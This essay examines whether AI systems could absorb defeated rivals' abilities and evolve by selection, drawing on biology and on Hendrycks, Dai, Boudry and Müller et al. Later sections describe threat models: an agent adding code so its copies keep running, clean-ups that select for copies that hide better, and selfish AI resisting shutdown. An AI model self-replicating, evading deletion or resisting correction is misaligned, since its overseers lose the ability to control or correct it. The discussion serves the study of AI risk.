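# Could AI systems absorb the capabilities of defeated rivals and evolve through competitive selection?

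## What the absorption argument claims and what it assumes

According to the absorption argument, when AI systems compete, some will do badly and lose their customers, funding or computers, and the winners will absorb whatever worked well in them. Absorption means that one AI system takes a working part or learned ability from another and uses it as its own. Each winner would then compete with other winners and absorb abilities from them in turn. Over many rounds, ability would build up as it did in biological evolution, without anyone planning the result.

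Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early version of the argument in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He imagined a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Programs run there alongside human minds copied into software, and all of them trade their work for memory and computing time. Some sell programs that buyers can add to their own minds. Programs and minds that earn too little to cover their upkeep "shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures". The closest present-day comparison Moravec offered was the growth, break-up and consolidation of corporations.

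Moravec's later essay *The Age of Robots*, published in the proceedings of a 1994 conference, makes the stronger claim that a winner takes a loser's skills. It describes robot-run companies and heavily altered humans, both of which Moravec calls "Exes", that have moved into the solar system, beyond the reach of Earth's voters and taxes. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and its space, materials, energy and "useful thoughts" then serve another's goals. This is a claim about ability only because it includes the "useful thoughts", since the other items are physical resources.

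Even in Moravec's account, Exes gain many abilities without forcibly absorbing rivals. They barter inventions, skills and entire personalities over communication links, and they settle most conflicts by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. Some negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance. In a 1995 *Wired* interview (archived in Elon University's predictions database), Moravec expected warfare among robots to be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

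Exes also change mostly by redesigning themselves. Selection occurs because their foresight is limited. Exes that make big mistakes, or too many small ones, perish, and the lucky few that survive start the next generations. *The Age of Robots* gives a rough account of inheritance. Each Ex keeps a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, one Ex may adopt part of another's, and the versions that work better become more common.

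### Five conditions

Moravec left open how one mind's thoughts could be made to work inside another. The question is more concrete for present-day AI, because a model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers commonly train one large general model, the base model, and make specialised versions from it. One method that takes little computing power is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one skill, and attach it to the unchanged base model. Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by averaging them. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, so it needs only those outputs.

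With those terms in hand, the argument comes down to five conditions:

- Transfer: an ability can come out of one system and work in another.
- Access: the winner can reach the loser's weights, outputs or code.
- Gain: the winner is better off after all costs, including any skills it loses in the process and any unwanted aims it takes in along with the ability.
- Inheritance: the gain passes to the winner's successors.
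- Selection: competition among systems, more than human choice, decides which systems have successors.

The argument needs all five assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a system borrows a rival's software tool for one job, and its next version ships without the tool. Transfer, access and gain all held, but nothing entered the lineage. A lineage is a line of systems in which each comes from the one before by copying, further training or redesign. Or suppose a developer takes over a rival's weights and later finds that the model still steers users toward the rival's products. The developer has then acquired an unwanted aim along with the ability.

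When Moravec presented the 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* at a NASA workshop, participants already doubted that merging minds would produce a gain. According to discussion notes that accompany one copy of the essay, they wondered whether a collective of merged minds might bog down in bureaucracy, with extra layers of communication outweighing whatever the merger had added. They also asked whether practically immortal entities would keep their competitive drive, which the notes trace to the machines' human origins, since people would have designed them to win markets.

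### What the winner takes

"Absorbing a rival" can mean taking its weights, learning from its outputs, reusing its code and tools, or taking only its computers, money and customers. Taking the weights transfers everything the model learned, including things its new owner does not know about. Learning from outputs transfers only what the rival's answers reveal. Code and tools, such as the software that lets a model search the web or keep notes between tasks, may work with a quite different model.

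Taking over a rival's computers, money and customers brings no new ability. Imagine two translation companies with identical machines. One has a model that translates 1,000 pages of French an hour, and the other has a model that translates only Finnish. When the Finnish company fails, the French company buys its machines and customer list and deletes the Finnish model. The French company can now translate 2,000 pages of French an hour, but it still cannot translate Finnish. It could use the new machines to train its own Finnish model, but then the ability would come from the training, and any other bankrupt firm's machines would have worked just as well.

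Competition could concentrate a whole economy in this last way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could let companies grow much larger (*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, 2019). In Dai's account, companies today stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things. Employees hide information, for example, and managers have to monitor them. Copies of one AGI that all serve the same person would avoid most of this cost, so a company staffed by them could profitably run a far larger part of the economy. That company would grow by copying its own AGI and would not need its rivals' capabilities.

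### Absorption without defeat

Absorbing a rival AI's capabilities does not require defeating it, because copying a model leaves the original running, whereas eating an animal destroys it. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, calls a powerful general model with publicly available weights an "open foundation model." Anyone can take abilities from such a model while its developer keeps winning customers.

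Defeating a rival is also not enough for absorption. A company that drives a rival out of business may never obtain the rival's weights, or may delete them or store them without ever using them. The rival's abilities are then erased rather than absorbed, but the two outcomes can look the same from the outside because both leave one system where there used to be two.

Defeat would matter mainly when it gives rivals access they didn't have before. A developer that guarded its weights while it was thriving may sell them to pay its debts when it is failing. This is a real but narrow route to absorption. The systems most worth copying are usually the ones that are winning, though a losing system is worth absorbing if it was excellent at something specific and failed for some other reason, such as price or bad management.

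Merger by agreement is another route on which nobody loses. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described it for two AIs that each have a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number for how much the system wants it. The two build a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, and then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. In symbols, if A and B build C,

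U_C = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where w, between 0 and 1, is A's share of the influence. Say that w is 0.6. An outcome worth 10 to A and nothing to B scores 6 for C, and the reverse scores 4. A compromise worth 7 to each scores 7, so C goes for the compromise. (Dai's full version also combines the two systems' prior beliefs in a weighted way.)

AIs might merge rather than trade because trading partners have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. Human companies that merge avoid some of these problems but take on a permanent one, since their staff still have interests of their own. Two AIs would only have to check once, while building the third AI, that it has the agreed utility function. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent in charge of everything.

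Such a merger can pass on abilities, just as an Ex can gain them by eating another and taking over its useful thoughts. The main difference is that A's and B's aims both survive in C, in proportion to their bargaining weights, whereas the loser in Moravec's account ends up serving someone else's goals entirely. Aims can also block a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, another 2019 post, Dai pointed out that an AI built to let a human shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one built differently. If merging greatly helps AIs compete, that safety feature puts an AI at a disadvantage.

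### What natural selection requires

The argument relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection is change in a population that happens because variants with some heritable traits leave more successors than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three requirements for it: variation (individuals differ), differences in fitness (variants survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (offspring resemble their parents in fitness). The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, loosened the third requirement so that the trait must be heritable but its advantage need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height is no longer an advantage by then.

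The list doesn't require genes. Any kind of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, which is why people can apply the scheme to software. More surprisingly, the list doesn't require rivalry either. Lewontin noted that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use, provided that one divides faster. He also recounts an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube containing a chemical that hinders copying. The ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal amounts and growing at those rates, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary form about 1,450 to 1 after 41 minutes, without defeating the other molecules or taking anything from them.

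Evolution can thus happen without defeat or absorption, so finding selection among AI systems would not by itself support the absorption argument. Removing losers is also not enough for evolution. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while none of its members reproduce. The mix of types changes, but this is at most a part of evolution by natural selection. The same would be true of a market that only retired bad models, with no new ones descending from the survivors.

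Godfrey-Smith's account makes it easier for AI systems to count as evolving in two other respects. Variation can be directed, so changes that engineers design count just as chance mutations do. Biology also has no deep theoretical division between natural and artificial selection, so a population of models can evolve in the full sense even if people do all the selecting. The selection condition in the list of five is stricter than anything biologists require because the absorption argument concerns a process that nobody steers.

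Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, call the two cases breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, while in an ecosystem scenario, success in an open environment determines this. Their paper also contains a present-day relative of Moravec's idea, in which systems can gain capabilities without any rival being defeated. The Brighter Side of News reports in its summary, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, that adapters, model merges and inherited weights let systems keep and recombine useful changes, and that language models can draw on huge libraries of public code, much as bacteria borrow resistance genes from other lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the next step that the paper envisages, in which a language model identifies the functions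 it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code that supplies them and builds it in.

People disagree about whether AI is anywhere near the ecosystem scenario, and about Dan Hendrycks's broader argument that natural selection will shape AI systems. The two scenarios are also hard to tell apart in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

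Competition can be fierce and still select very little, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments on Dai's 2019 post. Dai had suggested that countries which put one AGI in charge of their economies would outcompete the rest. Shah asked what would make the less efficient countries vanish. He argued that unless results affect survival, nothing like natural selection takes place, and one cannot infer that a quality will become common merely because parties compete over it. Dai answered that inefficient countries would lose resources and bargaining power even if they survived, and that military conflict and rivalry for prestige would also favor efficient countries earlier on. That is a fair reply about who ends up with power, but it gives less support to the absorption argument, which needs many rounds of success and succession. A few dozen countries going through one transition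 would provide hardly any.

Absorption also reduces the competition it depends on. Shah noted that when firms merge, their divisions stop competing with outside firms and survive or fail as a group, so the merged firm can no longer learn from watching which companies fail. Shah guessed that the loss would be small, and Dai replied that head office could keep separate accounts and close the divisions that lose money. It could, but head office would then be doing the selecting, as a breeder does. If mergers continued until only one system was left, Dai's singleton, selection among rival systems would stop.

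## Organisms that take working parts from others

Moravec imagined one Ex eating another and keeping its useful thoughts. Some bacteria do something similar when they kill their neighbours and build the dead cells' genes into their own chromosomes. An ordinary predator, such as a fox that eats a hare, breaks down its prey's proteins and DNA for energy and raw materials but doesn't gain its prey's abilities. Biologists long assumed that bacteria, too, used the DNA they took in mostly for energy, according to *Learning from losers* (Kirkup, 2017).

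### Killing a neighbour for its genes

The cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*, lives in water, where it clings to small crustaceans and feeds on chitin, the main material of their shells. Borgeaud, Metzger and colleagues (2015), in *The type VI secretion system of Vibrio cholerae fosters horizontal gene transfer*, found that growth on chitin switches on both the machinery that takes up DNA and the type VI secretion system, which works like a spring-loaded spear and injects toxic proteins into adjacent cells. Under the microscope, cells without immunity to the toxins died and released DNA that the attacking cells could take up.

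Matthey, Stutzmann and colleagues (2019), in *Neighbor predation linked to natural competence fosters the transfer of large genomic regions*, describe the sequence in more detail. Fragments of digested chitin prompt the cell to make a protein that turns on the uptake machinery. Once the population is dense, further regulators turn on the spear and shut down an enzyme that would otherwise destroy loose DNA. The spear then kills a neighbour, which bursts, and the killer pulls in the released DNA. If a piece closely matches part of the killer's chromosome, it can replace that part, so the killer gains new genes and loses old ones while its genome stays about the same size.

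To measure how much DNA a killer takes from its prey, Matthey and colleagues grew a pandemic strain on chitin for 30 hours with a prey strain from the Californian coast. The prey carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, so any killer that survived kanamycin must have taken up that gene. About 2 in every 10,000 had done so. The researchers sequenced 60 of these and found that they had acquired an average of almost 70,000 letters of prey DNA, a little under 2% of the genome. The longest unbroken stretch was 168,000 letters.

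Killing mattered because it gave access to the DNA. When Matthey and colleagues disabled the spear in both strains, uptake of the resistance gene fell by 99.7%. But when they left out the prey and added purified DNA after a day's growth, the bacteria took up DNA about as often, and in similar amounts, as they had from prey.

Loose DNA in the environment tends to come from cells that died because they were less fit, so their genes are less likely to be useful. Matthey and colleagues point out that the spear instead yields fresh DNA from healthy cells that lost a fight.

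Cooper, Tsimring and Hasty (2017), in *Inter-species population dynamics enhance microbial horizontal gene transfer and spread of antibiotic resistance*, filmed bacteria killing rivals, taking up their genes and passing those genes on. They put *Acinetobacter baylyi* in tiny chambers with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The *E. coli* carried a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself separately from the chromosome, with genes for a green fluorescent protein and resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. After about three hours, the *Acinetobacter* had killed every *E. coli* in view, and several had turned green. Their daughter cells were green too. In another run, the researchers added kanamycin after nearly 12 hours. Only the green *Acinetobacter*, which had acquired the resistance gene from the *E. coli*, kept growing, and 13 hours later they dominated the chamber.

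A mutant *Acinetobacter* that could not kill other cells acquired the resistance gene about 100 times less often than normal killers did. When the researchers mixed the mutants with normal killers, however, the mutants did almost as well as the killers, because any nearby cell can take up DNA from a burst one. One system can therefore defeat a rival while another absorbs the rival's abilities.

*Acinetobacter* needed more than access to the DNA to become resistant. It kept the resistance gene if the plasmid could copy itself in its new host or included a stretch that matched the *Acinetobacter* chromosome. A plasmid with neither feature produced no resistant cells.

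Taking up new genes can also put a cell in conflict with its own clones. *Horizontal Gene Transfer of Functional Type VI Killing Genes by Natural Transformation* (Thomas, Watve and colleagues, 2017) showed that *V. cholerae* can take up genes for new spear toxins and then dramatically outcompete its parent strain. Each toxin gene comes with a gene for immunity to that toxin, which the cell's former clones lack.

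### Gaining genes and partners without killing

Horizontal gene transfer is the movement of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. It has supplied 10–20% of the protein-coding genes in most bacterial genomes, according to *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues, 2023). That figure includes genes acquired by every route, and most routes do not require the recipient to kill anything.

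*Immune-deficient bacteria serve as gateways to genetic exchange and microbial evolution* (2026) describes three main routes for gene transfer between bacteria. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA, as *V. cholerae* does. In transduction, a virus multiplying in one cell packages some of that cell's DNA by mistake and delivers it to another. In conjugation, a living cell passes DNA, often a plasmid, to another by direct contact. Both cells then have the plasmid, and the recipient can pass it on. Conjugation is the most efficient of the three among the relatives of *E. coli*, according to *Multilayered molecular mechanisms and regulatory networks of aminoglycoside resistance in Enterobacteriaceae* (2026). It is also the closest match for the reuse of public code that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare with gene transfer, since the donor loses nothing.

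Some organisms have absorbed a whole partner. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026) recounts early models in which a primitive complex cell captured a bacterium and domesticated it. Biologists dispute whether the partnership began with predation. The host was probably related to the Asgard archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Archaea cannot engulf prey the way an amoeba does, but *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (2025) notes that some could have enclosed a partner by growing protrusions around it.

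The hydrogen hypothesis, which *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease* summarises, replaces the hunt with an exchange in which the bacterium gave off hydrogen that the host needed. *Eukaryogenesis* (2026) argues that an earlier exchange of this kind avoids the difficult step of turning a predator into a partner. *Phylogenetic Revisit to a Review on Predatory Bacteria* (2023) suggests instead that the ancestor of mitochondria may itself have been a weakened predator that the host failed to digest. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025) found that the order in which the host's genes duplicated does not completely fit any of the competing accounts.

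However the partnership started, the bacterium survived and kept reproducing inside the host, and cells now pass mitochondria to their offspring. Mitochondria contain more than 1,000 different proteins. Their own DNA encodes only about 1% of these, and the cell's nucleus encodes the rest, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*.

### Stolen chloroplasts

Some sea slugs take chloroplasts, the structures that carry out photosynthesis, from the algae they eat, but do not pass them to their offspring. The slugs pierce the algae, suck out the contents and keep the chloroplasts alive inside their own gut cells. They digest the algal nucleus, which holds most of the genes for building and repairing chloroplasts. The chloroplasts can still stay active for nearly a year, according to *A host organelle integrates stolen chloroplasts for animal photosynthesis*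 (Allard, Thies and colleagues, 2025).

Biologists suspected for years that the slugs had also acquired algal genes. Maeda, Takahashi and colleagues (2021), in *Chloroplast acquisition without the gene transfer in kleptoplastic sea slugs, Plakobranchus ocellatus*, sequenced a slug's genome, searched it for 614 algal photosynthesis genes and found none. When they ran the same kind of search on an alga's nuclear DNA, they found matches for 93% of those genes, so the method would very likely have detected them in the slug if they were there.

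The slugs do seem to benefit. In the same work, starved slugs lived an average of 195 days with a daily cycle of light and dark, compared with 156 days in constant darkness. But each group had only five animals, and an earlier study of closely related slugs had found no benefit. Photosynthesis in stolen chloroplasts may also help slugs reproduce, according to *Photosynthesis from stolen chloroplasts can support sea slug reproductive fitness* (2021).

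Yet nobody has found the chloroplasts in slug eggs or in young that have not begun to feed. Laetz and Wägele (2017) explain in *Chloroplast digestion and the development of functional kleptoplasty in juvenile Elysia timida* that each slug has to collect its own. Young *Elysia timida* cannot keep chloroplasts working until more than 15 days after they take adult form.

Transfer, access and gain can therefore all hold for a slug without inheritance. Suppose one slug happens to get unusually good chloroplasts and has twice as many young as its neighbours. Its young, like all the others, start with no chloroplasts, so the next generation is no better at photosynthesis. This kind of absorption can continue for millions of years without the absorbed ability building up, so it is not evolution. The slug's own means of keeping chloroplasts can evolve, however. Maeda and colleagues found that the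 slugs had extra copies of genes for immunity and for breaking down proteins, and that these genes were especially active in chloroplast-rich tissue.

### The advantage of combining lineages

If absorbed abilities are inherited, they can speed up evolution considerably. The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller explained why in what biologists now call the Fisher–Muller model. It concerns recombination, which combines heritable parts of two or more parents in one offspring.

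In a hypothetical population of 10,000, 1,000 individuals carry a variant A that gives them 10% more offspring, and another 1,000 carry a variant B, of a different gene, that gives them 8% more. Without recombination, the two groups compete until A's carriers displace everyone else and B disappears. The population can then regain B only through a new mutation, which will take about 100 generations on average if it occurs in one birth in a million.

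If 1% of A's carriers copy the other gene from a random member of the population in each generation, ten will do so in the first generation. One in ten possible donors carries B, so on average one of those ten will end up with both variants. If the two advantages multiply, it will have about 19% more offspring than the original type (1.10 × 1.08 = 1.188). The donor keeps its own copy of B.

In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations in Populations of Escherichia coli* (2007), Tim Cooper tested the model over 1,000 generations. Only some of his populations could exchange chromosomal genes by conjugation. Some also lacked a DNA repair gene, which made them mutate about 30 times faster, giving them many more useful mutations at once. In these fast-mutating populations, fitness rose by about 43% with recombination and 32% without it. At the normal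 mutation rate, it rose by 32% and 29%. One useful mutation took an average of 300 generations to spread through populations that could recombine and 900 in those that could not, but it appeared in only six populations.

Sharing therefore helped most when several lineages were improving at the same time, as the model predicts. Even then, populations that shared nothing made about three-quarters as much progress as populations that shared, so rapid improvement in a population is poor evidence that its members are absorbing one another's abilities.

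### Why transplanted genes fail

A gene that works well in one organism may not work in another, especially if its protein must fit together with many others. Burch and colleagues tested this with data from old genome-sequencing projects. To read the genomes of 74 species, laboratories had cut the DNA into fragments and inserted them into *E. coli*. Fragments that harmed *E. coli* would turn up less often, so the counts showed how well *E. coli* tolerated each gene.

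Genes transferred less successfully if their proteins interact with many others, or if they differed more from *E. coli*'s own version. The effect of this difference was larger for genes whose proteins have many interactions. This suggests that the foreign proteins fit badly with their new partners, because a gene's difference from the local version should not matter if the only problem were that the cell made too much of the protein.

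Other evidence is more mixed. Hao, Dewar and colleagues (2022), in *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity*, compared 134 species and found that chromosomal genes interact with about 2.6 times as many other genes as plasmid genes do. Plasmids often move between cells, so this fits the idea that less connected genes transfer more easily. But genes on the most mobile plasmids were no less connected than genes on less mobile plasmids, which the idea does not predict.

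Two genetic changes can also be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose two populations descend from an ancestor with genes a and b. In one population, a changes to A, which works well with b. In the other, b changes to B, which works well with a. No organism has had A and B together, so selection has never weeded out a bad combination. If the populations later interbreed, their hybrids may be sick or sterile. Biologists call these failures Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities. The risk grows quickly as lineages diverge. With 10 new variants in each lineage there are 100 untested pairs, and with 20 there are 400. Lineages that have been separate for longer may gain more from each other's genes, but more can also go wrong when they combine.

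### How far the comparison reaches

*Acinetobacter* shows that a winner can kill a rival, take over one of its abilities, and pass that ability to descendants that spread because of it. The process described in the absorption argument is therefore possible in principle. Biology also suggests that problems in AI may depend on whether a borrowed part fits its new system, what it replaces, and whether the next version keeps it.

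This evidence does not make it likely that AI systems meet the five conditions. Bacteria can use one another's genes because they inherited the same genetic code from a common ancestor, and *V. cholerae* can swap in a stretch of DNA only where it closely matches its own. Two AI models from different developers may have weights that do not match in this way, and some attempts to merge models fail. But engineers can test a combination and go back to a saved original if it works poorly, which a bacterium that takes in a harmful gene cannot do. The rates measured in bacteria therefore cannot be used to predict how quickly AI systems would gain abilities from one another.

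## The dispute over whether natural selection applies to AI

People decide which AI models to copy, sell and build on, whereas *Acinetobacter* cells divide without anyone choosing which ones. AI researchers, philosophers and biologists disagree about how much this difference matters. Their dispute is mostly about selection, the last of the five conditions, though one side also describes how an AI system could acquire working parts from others.

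### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them that way and some developers build unselfish ones. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention, just as a cuckoo profits from laying its eggs in other birds' nests without having a plan.

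Hendrycks argues that natural selection will apply to AI because AI systems will meet Lewontin's three requirements. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users will each adapt general models to their own purposes. They will differ in fitness, because people will copy, imitate and use some more than others. They will also resemble their predecessors, which Lewontin called heredity and Hendrycks calls retention. Hendrycks's term covers imitation and even training a new model from scratch with an old one's architecture and data.

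AI systems easily meet the broad requirement that new models resemble earlier ones, but a new model can resemble its predecessor in many ways and still lack a skill that the predecessor took from a rival.

Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example of evolution outside biology. Google's Chrome won users with new features, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost them as it became slow and failed to display many sites properly. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and turned to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The loser thus absorbed technology from the winner, without taking anything away from Chrome. Hendrycks sketches a similar future for AI, in which companies copy designs more capable than their own. Abilities could build up through such copying, but defeat would contribute only by giving losers a reason to copy.

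Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human choice through gradual delegation. A company might first give an AI system detailed instructions for writing advertisements and check the results. After a year without corrections, the company drops the checks and just asks for a new campaign based on what has worked before. Later it gives the system a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, so a company that refuses falls behind. The pressure is greater in war. Leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but a 100% chance of losing the war without them, may well take the risk.

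Hendrycks also notes that people could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's language models learn abilities that their developers did not expect. He quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. This bears on selection too, because people who cannot control a system may be unable to choose its successors.

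Hendrycks argues that selection would favour selfish AI systems because they have more ways to persist. A company is less likely to switch off a system that is deeply embedded in its operations than one it can easily remove. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent that never breaks the law, and some extra ones. Evolution also produces altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual routes to it would protect people. Animals that return favours need partners with something to offer, and people may eventually have little to offer advanced AI. An instinct to help relatives would protect people even less, since an AI system's closest relatives are other AI systems.

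The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is the step from delegating work to losing control of how AI systems reproduce. A company that lets an AI system run its marketing can still choose a different system next year. For the argument to hold, AI systems must also run the projects that build new AI systems, and people must lose their say over the results.

### Breeding and natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's requirements but deny that selfishness follows. They object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts the results from what blind selection does in the wild. They are also responding to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom they quote as predicting that if people programmed AI systems incorrectly, natural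 selection would favour those that put their own survival first.

Dogs meet all three requirements for selection: they vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of that temperament, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Biological theory allows this, but Boudry and Friederich point out that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

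The rest of the framework comes from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy their traits, whether small changes in design produce small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be a clear case of natural selection on one dimension and a marginal case on another. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves very well but produce no new variants for selection to act on.

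Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection. Engineers make large leaps, sometimes replacing a whole design at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers also borrow from one another, so lineages mix. Most importantly, intelligent people with some foresight guide both the changes and the selection.

Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection has less effect as improvements spread across lineages. If so, absorption would weaken the process that is supposed to reward it. For example, if five competing agents all adopted the same good memory tool within a month, none would gain on the others, and the tool would no longer affect which agent wins.

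But selection can still act on the tool, which has spread by displacing other memory tools. Bacteria still evolve by natural selection even though they swap genes, and Cooper's *E. coli* populations adapted faster when they could swap genes. Heavy borrowing would therefore weaken selection among whole AI systems, but it would not stop useful parts from accumulating.

Boudry and Friederich call present-day AI domesticated because people control its reproduction. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army that keeps only its deadliest AI systems is selectively breeding them, much as people have bred fighting dogs.

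Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could produce dangerous AI that no company wanted. They reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, partly because customers and regulators punished failures. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. These cases show that competition can reward safety, but a harmful tendency in an AI model, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed for a long time. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than a reactor and has many more uses. They answer that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

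Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks, but they expect the same dangers as he does if AI systems "go feral", meaning that the systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money.

### How an AI system could choose its own parts

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such conditions may be approaching. Their *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, concerns AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It is a Perspective, which argues from existing research instead of reporting a new experiment, and it draws on biology and decades of experiments with self-copying computer programs. Their account of how absorption could work is the fullest recent one, and it combines three advantages that AI has over most organisms.

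One advantage is that AI systems can pass on what they learn. Further training changes a model's weights, and every later copy contains the changes, whereas a weightlifter's children do not inherit their parent's muscles. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. The article *Instrumental succession* applies this idea to a language model's initial training, in which the words and phrases that people use most often become part of the model's structure.

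AI systems also have reusable parts, such as adapters and public code. Their remaining advantage over bacteria is foresight. Open Forum describes how a language model could look for the code it needs, which a bacterium cannot do with genes.

A hypothetical agent runs on rented servers and stops whenever its access key expires. It works out that it needs to renew its keys, finds a public program that does this, tests it and adds it to its own files. Any copies it makes afterwards can also renew their keys, so they keep running while other agents stop. If the agent keeps copying itself, agents with the program will become more common.

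Most of the five conditions apply at some point in this sequence. Access is easy because the code is public. Transfer requires the program to run in the agent's own software, and gain requires the agent to have diagnosed its problem correctly. Inheritance depends on where the agent stores the program, since a copy of the agent will not receive a program held only in temporary memory. Selection starts only when differences between agents affect how many copies they leave.

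The sequence doesn't require a defeated rival, and the program's author doesn't even have to be a competitor. The example is also easier than many real cases because the ability is stored in its own file. A rival's skill at diplomacy, for instance, may be spread across billions of weights, with no separate file to copy.

Even if all this worked, people could still be doing the selecting. Müller and colleagues class much current evolutionary work as a breeder scenario, including methods where developers generate many variants of a prompt or model and keep those that score best. They think some newer methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests that version. Because the agents write code, improvements can also make them better at improving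 themselves.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that two sets of coding problems, both designed by people, largely determine which agents have offspring. That puts the Darwin Gödel Machine in the breeder category by Müller and colleagues' own definition. The system is better evidence that one version can pass a gain to the next than that competition has escaped human control.

### Controls that select for escape

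If AI systems began to reproduce on their own, attempts to stop them could make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control favours the systems that can get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million ordinary copies of an agent are loose on the internet, along with 100 copies of a variant that hides better. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the variant copies. After one clean-up, 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 variant copies remain. After three, one ordinary copy and about 12 variant copies remain. The clean-ups have removed nearly everything, but if the survivors multiply, most of the new population will be good at hiding.

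The effect depends on copies that reproduce and pass on their ability to hide. It does not arise when a company withdraws a model from its own servers, because the model is not making new copies of itself. The clean-ups also select for escaping deletion, which may have little to do with general ability, so copies could become very hard to delete without absorbing anything from one another or improving at other tasks.

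Müller and colleagues do not think domestication will prevent this outcome. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and wool, which do not affect whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes this contrast in a caption. It adds that an organism does not need superior intelligence to manipulate another, since the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

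Boudry responds that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers now far outplay every human without having become harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate must come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that great skill can exist without such a desire, but they are less informative about agents that write to people and run code, because persuading people and getting into computer systems are much closer to the skills an agent would need to escape.

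### The exchange of mid-2026

Boudry published a version of his objections in Quillette in May 2026, under the title *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, then sent PNAS a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". He explains in *What Does AI Want?* that the letter condenses the arguments of his longer essay about the brooms.

Much of the exchange concerns who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, although anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if developers select for docility, social media platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think selection by so many different parties resembles ecology more than farming.

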